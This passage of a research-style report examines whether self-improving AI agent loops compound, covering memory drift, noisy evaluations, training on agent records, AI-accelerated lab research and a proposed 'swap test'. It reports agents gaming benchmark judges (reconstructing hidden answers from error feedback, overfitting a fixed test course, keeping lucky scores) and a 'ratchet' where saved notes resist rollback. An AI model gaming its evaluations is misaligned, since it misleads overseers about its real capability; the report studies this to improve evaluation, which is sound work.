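A loop can avoid such losses by testing each revision, but only if the test can detect them. When Fang and colleagues retested unchanged systems, about 3% of outcomes changed in some loops and about 10% in others. Depending on the loop, 50% to 96% of the improvements it had accepted on LoCoMo were small enough to be due to this variation. MemPro had recorded 98 questions as repaired in its late revisions. When the researchers tested the versions before and after each revision three times each, only 4 of those questions were wrong every time before and right every time after.

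Failures can also mislead the agent that writes the revisions. On LoCoMo, 31% of the failures reported to MemPro disappeared when the researchers repeated the question, and another 34% remained even when the model received the necessary evidence. Changing the memory system could not be expected to fix either group.

Fang and colleagues then added checks to MemPro. The agent learned which failures recurred, could narrow any revision that broke questions, and could keep a revision only if it reliably fixed more questions than it reliably broke. Accuracy on the development questions rose from 76.0% to 92.3%, compared with 86.7% for the original method. In a separate comparison on held-out questions, with five runs of each method, accuracy rose 4.8 points with the checks and 3.2 without them. That difference could be due to chance. The checks made results more consistent from run to run, but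 they did not make progress accelerate.

### When more notes make an agent worse

In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a reversal as well as a plateau in the gains. They had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol work through 450 software tasks in a fixed order while different memory systems collected lessons. At intervals, they tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 tasks that it never learned from. Two existing systems, AWM and ReasoningBank, helped at first, but the agent later did worse with either one than with no memory. This happened sooner on the tasks it had not learned from.

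The researchers' own system, Hippo, compares several attempts at the same task before writing a lesson. It then checks the lesson against related notes, merges duplicates and replaces outdated advice. After 400 tasks, the agent using Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones. These scores were 24 and 22 percentage points higher than those of the better existing system on each set. Hippo had kept 83 notes, compared with 270 for AWM and 665 for ReasoningBank. A version of Hippo that only added notes scored 14 points lower than the full system on the early tasks and 16 points lower on the unseen ones. The experiment used one sequence of tasks and one model, but this last comparison suggests that how a system maintains its notes can determine whether they keep helping.

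Performance can decline when later sessions rely on a saved mistake. On a benchmark of web tasks, Song and colleagues found that the scoring program sometimes accepted "N/A" as the correct answer when the agent had failed to complete its search. A memory system that uses only the score records this as a success, and later sessions may copy the incomplete search. When the researchers removed the step that checked the agent's reasoning and used the score alone, success rates fell by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points across five websites. *UMEM* (2026) describes the same process over long streams of tasks, in which memory systems reuse notes that contain subtle errors, and the errors multiply.

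How far this goes depends on whether later sessions correct the mistake. Suppose an agent writes one note per session after reading the note from the session before. If the earlier note is correct, the new one is wrong 5% of the time. If a wrong note leads to another wrong note half the time, the share of wrong notes settles at about 9%. If a wrong note always leads to another, the share keeps rising and reaches 64% after 20 sessions.

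Correct notes can also do harm by crowding out better ones. If an agent reads only the ten notes that seem most relevant to a task, every new note on the same subject competes for those ten places. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that ordinary memory updates can remove or suppress notes that used to help, so the agent gets worse at tasks it had mastered. According to the paper, developers usually measure progress only on new tasks and would miss this loss. Reading every note instead would fill the context window, and a very large playbook may have hurt the smaller model in Yusen Hu's thesis.

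Tidying the notes can fail too. On the web tasks, the agent succeeded 64.2% of the time without memory and 72.9% with Hippo. When Song and colleagues let the system freely rewrite and merge existing notes, success fell to 54.6%, lower than with no memory. Hippo instead adds or deletes whole notes and leaves the rest unchanged, much as ACE does to keep its playbook from collapsing.

### Shortcuts that raise the score

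A loop that keeps whatever scores best will also keep tricks that exploit the test. ByteDance Seed found several such tricks while developing its benchmark. In a task to predict fluid flow, the judge reported the size of the error for each hidden case. One agent made more than 400 submissions, used these errors to work out the answers, and put the answers in a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, while the best solution based on physics scored 0.165.

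Another agent trained a controller to make a simulated robot walk, and the judge tested the controller on a single fixed course. It scored 301.5 on that course but averaged about 12 in 100 other trials. In a third task, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. Much of its apparent progress therefore came from keeping the score of its luckiest game.

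The team revised or removed the affected tasks and added safeguards, so these cases did not inflate the published results. Such cases matter for longer loops because an agent could save the trick as a successful method and reuse it in every later round. On a graph of scores, the jump from 0.165 to 1.0 would look like a sudden gain in capability.

### Restoring an earlier version

If an agent has changed for the worse, a person can restore an old version of its instructions. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether this undoes the change when the agent also has a memory. The agent, which used GPT-4.1 mini, began with a self-description that told it to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that told it to be concise and decisive. The agent then talked with a user who wanted quick answers with few caveats, and it saved notes about the conversations.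 Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the notes.

A stronger model, GPT-4.1, rated the agent's advice on five risky decisions, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment. The ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no notes | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no notes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with notes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
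| Original description restored, with notes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

After the restoration, the agent kept 68% of the shift towards a decisive style ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0)). Tallam calls this a ratchet, because a change spreads from the description to the memory and is then harder to reverse. The larger worry is gradual drift, in which each update seems reasonable but together they produce behaviour that nobody approved.

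Tallam describes the result as preliminary, since it comes from one family of models and five tasks. The agent may also have simply been following a saved request, because the user had explicitly asked it to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. Testing whether the edited description made a lasting difference would require running the same conversations under the original description and comparing the notes. The experiment also measured the style of the advice, not whether the agent had become more or less capable.

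The ratchet depends on restoring only part of the harness. Because the model is frozen, returning every file to an earlier version would restore the agent's earlier behaviour, apart from random variation and any changes the agent had made in the outside world. But it would also delete every useful note written since that version, so someone who wants to keep the useful notes has to identify the harmful ones.

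## Can gains made in the prompt be trained into the model?

An agent whose harness has stopped improving can still help produce a better model, because developers can train on the records of its work. The limit on what prompts can achieve depends on the model's weights, so a new model has a new limit and the agent can start improving its harness again. In small experiments, training on these records added a few points to the gains from harness changes alone. AI also appears to be speeding up model development at the largest companies, but the evidence does not show how much persistent prompts contribute.

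### How a better harness can produce a better model

An agent with a better harness completes more tasks, so it produces more records of successful work. A developer filters those records, usually with an automatic check, and trains the model on them to make the successful behaviour more likely. The trained model then runs in the harness, an evolver revises the harness to suit the new model, and the agent produces the next set of records.

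A better harness can also make the filtered records more accurate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, and the check accepts every success and 5% of failures. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the developer keeps 200 real successes and 40 false ones, so 17% of the training data is wrong. If a new harness raises the success rate to 40%, the developer keeps 400 real successes and 30 false ones, and the wrong share falls to 7%.

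The harness matters even more when a task is almost too hard for the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage

(r − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If better instructions raise its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 57%, and many more tasks become useful for training.

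Let C_k be the highest score that model generation k can reach with any harness. Harness edits can bring the agent close to C_k, and training then moves the ceiling to C_{k+1}. The process accelerates across generations if

R_k = (C_{k+1} − C_k) / (C_k − C_{k−1})

stays above 1. This is possible even if the gains within each generation shrink, so the plateaus in experiments with frozen models do not rule it out. But each generation takes far longer than a round of prompt edits, because developers have to train and test a large model.

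### Changing the harness and the weights together

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of this process. Claude Opus 4.6 read records of an agent's attempts and edited the agent's prompts, tools and control code. With the agents' model weights unchanged, these edits raised the best score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, where the small model Qwen3.5-9B went from 53% to 97%.

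Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B while Opus revised its harness. They used 103 GAIA questions, which require web searches and other tools, and 100 shopping tasks from WebShop. In each round, the agent attempted every task and a fixed program scored the results. Opus edited the harness using records from the last four rounds, and GRPO updated Qwen's weights using the same records. Training therefore needed no extra attempts, which are the most resource-intensive part of the process.

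On GAIA, each group contained eight attempts at one question, made with up to four versions of the harness. Suppose the six oldest attempts failed and the two made with the newest version succeeded. With rewards of 0 and 1, the successes would have an advantage of +1.73 and the failures one of −0.58, so the model would learn to do more of what had worked with the new version.

| Condition | GAIA (%) | WebShop (%) |
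|---|---|---|
| First harness, untrained model | 20.3 | 36.0 |
| Harness changes only, best round | 37.4 | 49.0 |
| Harness changes and training, best round | 41.7 | 54.0 |
| Harness changes only, last round | 36.4 | 46.0 |
| Harness changes and training, last round | 39.8 | 50.0 |

In the best rounds, harness changes accounted for 17.1 of the 21.4 points gained on GAIA and 13 of the 18 on WebShop. Training added the other 4.3 points on GAIA and 5.0 on WebShop. That is four or five tasks on each benchmark, so luck could explain much of the difference. However, the trained agent did at least as well as the untrained one in every round after training took effect. Chen and colleagues again had no held-out tasks, so the gains may not carry over to new tasks.

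They interpret the result as breaking a "scaffolding ceiling", where the model can no longer use what the harness offers. But the trained agent also peaked and then declined, so training seems to have raised the ceiling a little without removing it. They also did not compare this method with training under an unchanged harness, which might have produced a similar improvement. Opus wrote every revision and its weights never changed, so training Qwen could not produce a better evolver.

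Training could also make a harness's faults harder to remove. In a run with a frozen Claude Sonnet 4.6, one edit raised the GAIA score from 74.8% to 79.6%, partly by letting the agent exploit patterns in how the scoring program checked answers. The system identified the problem a round later, and the next edit restricted the tool responsible. If the model had been training during those rounds, it would have been rewarded for exploiting the patterns, and editing the harness would not have removed that behavior from its weights. A developer could restore an older copy of the weights but would lose any useful training done since.

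A declining harness would also supply worse records for training. When GPT-5.4 used a single harness for all the GAIA questions, its score peaked at 73.8% and fell to 49.5% by the fifteenth round, even though the system rejected any edit that broke a solved question. It counted a question as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. A question whose success rate per attempt fell from 90% to 60% would still pass 84% of the time, so small losses accumulated unnoticed. With separate versions of the harness for different groups of questions, the agent's score reached 87.4% and did not decline.

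### Training the model that writes the prompts

A developer can also train the evolver. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) did this with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy, the solver, stayed frozen and attempted tasks. The other, the evolver, read the records of three or five attempts and rewrote the system prompt. During training, the evolver wrote eight prompts from the same records, and the solver repeated the tasks with each one. GRPO then made the evolver more likely to write prompts like those that had worked best.

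The researchers tested each evolver on types of task absent from its training, so it could not succeed by memorising a good prompt. For example, an evolver that had practised on cleaning and heating objects in ALFWorld had to work out how to help the solver cool them. In each test, the evolver wrote ten prompts in a row, seeing new attempts each time, and the researchers reported the best prompt's score. The table gives average success rates over six types of task. In the second row, the evolver wrote prompts for ALFWorld after training only on MiniHack, a set of small grid-based games.

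| Test | First prompt | Untrained, 3 attempts | Trained, 3 attempts | Untrained, 5 attempts | Trained, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task types, same benchmark | 23.4 | 34.3 | 37.7 | 31.3 | 39.9 |
| MiniHack to ALFWorld | 36.0 | 52.3 | 43.9 | 48.2 | 54.0 |

On new task types from the same benchmark, training the evolver increased its average gain over the first prompt by about a third with three attempts and doubled it with five. The solver stayed the same, so the improvement came from better prompts. This is direct evidence that training can raise the evolver's skill, which is a_t in the earlier model of the gain ratio.

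The skill transferred less reliably to ALFWorld, the other benchmark. The evolver trained with three attempts did worse than the untrained one on all six types of task. With five attempts, training helped on four of the six, including an increase from 21.9% to 40.6% on tasks that involved heating an object. But the untrained evolver did better with three attempts than with five, and the evolver trained with five attempts beat that stronger version by only 1.7 points on average.

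Shalev and colleagues also report that the evolver kept improving its prompts beyond the four rounds it had practised, but their evidence for this is weak. Between 32.5% and 55% of the best prompts came after the fourth round, depending on the benchmark and the number of attempts. If all ten prompts in a run were equally good, chance alone would put 60% of the best ones there. The researchers also trained each evolver only once. To test whether the gains compound, they would have to train it again on records from its own improved prompts and see whether the next gain was larger.

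### A persistent loop that edits training code

A persistent loop can also improve a model by changing the code that trains it. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a system called autoresearch, which he had tried on nanochat, his program for training small chat models. Karpathy writes instructions in a text file, and an agent edits the training code, trains a small model and measures how well the model predicts unseen text. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour. It keeps a change if the score improves and reverts it otherwise, so improvements accumulate in the code.

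Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. It had tested them on a 12-layer network, and they also worked on a 24-layer one. The result on the larger network matters because, in 700 trials, some changes will lower the smaller network's error by luck. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the improvements cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. *Nanochat*, a guide to the code, gives a later time of 1.65 hours, but that does not show that the agent caused the further improvement.

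An 11% reduction from 20 changes is only about 0.6% per change. If every training run took 11% less time, the same computers could complete only about 12% more runs in the next search. If gains were proportional to the number of runs, the gain ratio would fall below 1 if the supply of useful changes shrank by more than 11% from one search to the next.

The experiment also did not close the self-improvement loop. The agent improved the training of nanochat, a small model, but a different and much stronger model did the research, so the faster training did not make the agent a better researcher. A large AI company can close this loop by having its best model help train its successor.

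### AI-assisted research at the large companies

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this process at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Since October 2025, the models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

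METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). But outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

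This assessment measures how fast a whole company progresses. Anthropic's agents can keep notes and instruction files, but its models, research tools and computing power were changing at the same time. To isolate the effect of persistent prompts, METR would have needed to compare research teams whose agents had them with similar teams whose agents did not.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The rise from 23% to 46% cannot be credited to the agents' notes, because OpenAI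 had released better models since March and researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over.

An agent that tests hundreds of small changes or monitors training runs can save researchers a lot of time without inventing a major new method. The 20 changes to nanochat were small improvements of this kind.

### Whether AI's contribution is already compounding

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this may be happening. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Finding better methods requires both research labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square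 root of labour, so tripling it requires nine times as much labour.

Researchers also use up the easy ideas first, which makes new ones harder to find, so Cotra estimates that AI may now be multiplying each researcher's labour by about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported a factor of about twelve. If better models keep raising this factor, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

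A doubled pace could also be a single jump followed by steady progress. An analysis by the research group Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023. The best explanation was a jump when reasoning models arrived, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, followed by a steady trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. Mowshowitz accepts that one jump, with Claude Mythos, could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models, and that the case for a faster trend depends on the scores of unreleased models.

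The amount that AI contributed is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. After allowing for extra experimental compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%. If the pace rises from 1 to 1.9 times its old level, a 50% share would account for 0.45 of the 0.9 increase, and an 80% share would account for 0.72.

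Faster coding may also leave other work as the bottleneck. Thomas Kwa considers the case in which everything besides coding is a strict bottleneck, and a reader of the post calculates that if such work used to take half of researchers' time, even instant coding could at most double their output. At OpenAI, people still do much of that other work. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) states that they set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in code and experiments because research has many potential bottlenecks.

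Tadepalli's equation also gives a rough idea of how much persistent prompts might contribute. If better notes and instructions made a company's research labour 20% more productive and its experimental compute stayed the same, progress would be about 11% faster. If the resulting models wrote better notes, the next increase might be larger, but the company would still have to train each new model before its agents could use it.

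## What experiment would detect a self-accelerating loop?

To test whether gains compound, an experimenter can save every version of an agent's harness and have each version improve a fresh copy of the same agent. If later versions produce larger improvements with the same resources, the agent has become better at making improvements. Rising scores in an ordinary run cannot show this, because the system making the improvements and the system solving the tasks change together.

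Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) illustrate the problem in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* with two solvers that both score zero. Any evolver, good or bad, adds 10 points to the first and 80 to the second. If an early evolver works on the first solver and a later one works on the second, the later evolver looks eight times better although the two are equally skilled. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues recommend a "swap test", in which an earlier and a later evolver start from the same system with the same budget.

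### The design

1. Choose one model, fix its version and settings, and use it as both evolver and solver.
2. Run the loop for 16 rounds on development tasks, saving a complete copy of the harness each time, from H_0 to H_16.
3. Build a fresh solver, S, with a simple harness that already works. Have it attempt practice tasks of a kind that the loop never met, and keep the records.
4. Give each saved harness the same records and the same limits on tokens, time and test runs, and let it revise S. Discard any changes it makes to itself.
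5. Score each revised solver on held-out tasks, and repeat the last two steps many times for each version.

If S_k is the fresh solver after a revision by H_k, the improvement is

G_k = J(S_k) − J(S)

In the rough model from earlier, a gain is the evolver's skill multiplied by the supply of useful changes. Every version here has the same supply, so differences in G_k reflect skill. If G_16 is reliably larger than G_0, the loop is compounding.

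To estimate r, the experimenter also has to measure the supply by having H_0 revise the solver from each round. Suppose successive versions improve the fresh solver by 6.0, 7.2 and 8.6 points, while H_0 improves successive solvers by 6.0, 4.2 and 2.9. Skill then grows by about 20% per round and supply falls by about 30%, so r is roughly 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the gains still shrink.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots, describes two forms of the comparison. In the first, as above, both evolvers receive the same records. In the second, each collects its own within equal limits. The second form is worth running too, because a better evolver may choose better experiments.

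### Controls

A harness can seem more skilled because it tests more candidates. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent that improves written procedures reached a pass rate of 47.5% on one set of tasks when it could try one candidate and 82.5% when it could try eight. The harnesses being compared therefore need equal limits. A further comparison gives H_0 the same total computation as the 16-round loop to make repeated attempts at revising S. If the best of those attempts, chosen on separate validation tasks, matches the revision by H_16, the loop did no better than plain search.

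To test whether the advantage comes from the saved notes, the experimenter can delete them from H_16 and leave its code intact. Copying H_16 to a fresh agent on a clean machine shows whether the advantage depends on something outside the harness, such as leftover files or cached answers. Companies sometimes change a hosted model without notice, so the experimenter should alternate runs of early and late harness versions.

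A large rise from G_0 to G_16 might only mean that H_0 was poor. Adding a harness written by experienced programmers as another evolver shows whether the loop found anything better than ordinary engineering would have.

Testing on new task families rules out stored answers as the explanation for an improvement. Notes about AppWorld's login functions, for example, would help H_16 revise any AppWorld agent, even if H_16 were bad at revising agents in general. Chen and colleagues did not accept one published comparison as a swap test because the later system had inherited research notes containing parts of solutions to the new tasks. They also cite the Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent whose score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the tasks that guided its evolution but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks.

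A percentage score cannot rise above 100%, so the experimenter can instead report the length of task that a solver completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes people. This requires tasks that take people anywhere from minutes to weeks, with the times estimated before the test begins.

Existing benchmarks already include some of these controls. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points to SEAR, which separates the effect of retained experience from the effects of repeated attempts, familiarity with the tasks, privileged information, larger budgets and chance. *What Improves, Who Drives It* lists EvoAgentBench, which compares evolving and non-evolving agents on unseen tasks.

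### How many tasks and runs?

If a solver passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Huang and colleagues used 448 tasks for the final scores in Evo-Bench. With that many tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.4 points for a single run and about 3.3 points for the difference between two independent runs, so a 3-point gain is less than one standard error.

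To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection (the power). With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.03, n is about 4,400. With only 448 tasks, the difference would have to be about 9.4 points to be detected with the same power.

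Giving both solvers the same tasks reduces this number, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If the two solvers get different results on a share d of the tasks, then

n = (d − δ²) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Detecting a 3-point gain requires about 1,730 tasks if paired results differ on 20% of them, and about 860 if they differ on 10%. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, uses a similar paired calculation to report the smallest detectable difference between models.

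Small benchmarks can miss large effects even with pairing. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a paired test on 60 tasks needs at least six changed results, all in the same direction, to reach significance. Such a test would detect a true 5-point improvement only 7.9% of the time. Large benchmarks can have the same problem when the differences are small. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), 11 of 40 pairwise rankings on one public leaderboard did not meet the 80% standard.

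Repeating each task also helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example in which sampling more answers per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

Claims about a second round need far more data than claims about one gain. The difference between the second gain and the first is

g_2 − g_1 = J_2 − 2J_1 + J_0

With independent runs on 448 tasks, the difference between the first and second gains has a standard error √6 times that of one score, or 5.8 points. The second gain would have to exceed the first by about 16 points for an 80% chance of detection, and detecting a 3-point difference would take about 13,000 tasks per version. Most reported gains per round are only a few points, so they rarely show whether r is above or below 1. The swap test is more efficient because the starting score J(S) cancels in G_16 − G_0, leaving only two scores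 to compare.

Adding tasks does not remove the variation between runs, since the same evolver may write a good revision in one run and a bad one in the next. In the Hyperagents transfer test, the five gains from the transferred evolver had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 3-point difference between H_0 and H_16 takes about 35 runs of each, or 31,360 task attempts in total if every run uses 448 held-out tasks. Detecting a 10-point difference takes only about five runs of each.

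### Guarding against false improvement

A loop's score can rise steadily even if none of its proposals help. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop testing 99 useless proposals and keeping each new best score will accept 4.2 of them on average. If the errors are independent, its final score will be about 2.5 standard errors too high, or 6 points on a 448-task benchmark.

The eight-day run in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and two further runs accepted four and two. The average of 4.3 is close to what chance would produce, so the number of accepted changes is poor evidence of progress. The agents from the eight-day run also improved on four benchmarks that were not used to select them, which is better evidence.

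*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that revises an agent and tests each revision on held-out questions before accepting it. The agent answers questions about long chat histories. After a batch of failures, ordinary software uses fixed rules to find the most common cause that the loop can address. A model then writes a revision, usually a few lines for the prompt. The revision must reduce that kind of failure on 50 practice questions without lowering overall accuracy, and then not lower accuracy on 100 held-out questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its weights fixed, both answered the questions and wrote the revisions.

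Nakajima ran the loop on five random splits of the questions into practice and held-out sets. The loop accepted 14 of 44 revisions. Of the rest, one failed a basic code check, 27 failed on the practice questions, and two failed on the held-out questions. Held-out accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points in four splits and by 1 point in the fifth. In an earlier run, accuracy had risen by 18 points on the practice questions but only 4 on the held-out ones, so most of the apparent gain was specific to the practice set.

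The fifth division exposed a weakness in the gate, which accepted any revision that did not lower the held-out score. Five prompt revisions passed with measured gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points. The final system fixed seven answers and broke six. Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of about 2 points, stopping when gains level off, and testing the final system on a third set of questions. The third set matters because each decision reuses the same 100 held-out questions, gradually making them less independent.

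These results also show how easily an experimenter could miscalculate the gain ratio. In the best division, four accepted revisions had measured gains of 8, 5, 8 and 10 points, which add up to 31, yet the total gain was only 10. Nakajima describes each figure as a comparison with the system just before the revision. But the last figure matches the total gain, and both reflect 11 answers fixed and one broken, which suggests that the comparisons may have been with the original system. In that case, the gains per round were 8, −3, 3 and 2 points, and the apparent acceleration disappears.

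*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a stricter test for accepting changes when a loop uses the same benchmark repeatedly. The experimenter sets a limit, such as 5%, on the chance that the loop accepts even one false improvement in the whole run. In live experiments, none of the accepted changes were false, compared with up to 20.7% under other methods, and there was almost no loss in final performance.

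New questions do not help if the grader makes the same mistakes as the model in the loop. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model judged its own answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so the final test should use executable checks or known answers where possible.

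In their September 2026 survey, Wen and others compare self-improving systems on independent testing, control of resources, transfer to other tasks, and evaluation over several rounds. They conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but that nobody has shown that this improvement reliably accelerates.

Chen and colleagues examined how often studies meet such standards. Of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% used test tasks that played no part in choosing changes, and 22% tested the results of at least two runs of the whole loop. An AI assistant did much of the classification, and the shares were lower, at 45% and 14%, in a random sample that people checked. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver ran a swap test with equal budgets.

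### Tests that come close

One of those four is *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), in which the original improver added 4.9 points to a system and an updated one added 7.2. In *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (2026), the gain from the same starting agent rose from 5.7 to 6.9 points, and it rose in all five repetitions. But MetaRSI can change training data and procedures, and the system in *Drafting Agents* trains its improver, so neither isolates the effect of persistent text.

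In *RSIFlow*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the evolver's weights fixed and applied five saved versions of it to the same initial solver. The average gains across three kinds of task were, in order, 3.6, 3.4, 10.3, 12.3 and 13.8 points. The first, second and fifth versions changed only the solver's harness, while the third trained its weights and the fourth revised its answers. The rise from 3.6 to 13.8 points between the first and fifth versions is therefore the most relevant published result.

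However, the evolver had gathered its experience on the same three kinds of task. One revision by the fifth version brought the solver to an average score of 51.3%, about the same as the full five-round process (51.2%). That version may therefore have been passing on lessons from earlier rounds instead of diagnosing the fresh solver better. Repeating the test on new kinds of task, with equal budgets and several runs per version, would help distinguish these explanations.

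*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes an "ignition test" with fixed models. An evolved agent and a human-built one each had three 50-step runs to improve the same research agent. Their average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The evolved agent approached its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built one. The runs varied so much that the paper treats this result as inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much. Both scores were also close to the 0.778 reached in the original eight-day run, so the tasks may have left little room for a better improving agent to produce a higher score.

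### Possible results

The table assumes that the experimenter chose the main comparison, the scale and the number of runs in advance.

| Result | Meaning for the claim |
|---|---|
| The loop's task scores rise, but G_k stays flat within a narrow margin of error | The agent accumulates useful lessons without getting better at improving itself. The fourth step fails for this loop. |
| G_k rises, but H_0 does as well with the loop's total compute | Extra search explains the gain. |
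| G_k rises only on familiar kinds of task | The harness stores knowledge about those tasks, not a better way to improve agents. |
| G_k rises, then levels off near the human-written harness | The loop repaired a weak starting point. This saves engineering work but does not lead to rapid growth. |
| G_k rises on new kinds of task with every control in place, but r stays below 1 | Gains compound but still shrink. The total may be large if r is close to 1. |
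| G_k keeps rising and r stays above 1 for many rounds on a scale with no near ceiling | The loop accelerates over the range tested. Short rounds would make rapid capability gain a practical concern. |
| G_k falls | Self-revision is damaging the evolver, and further rounds are likely to make it worse. |
| The margin of error includes both no change and a large rise | The test is inconclusive and needs more runs. |
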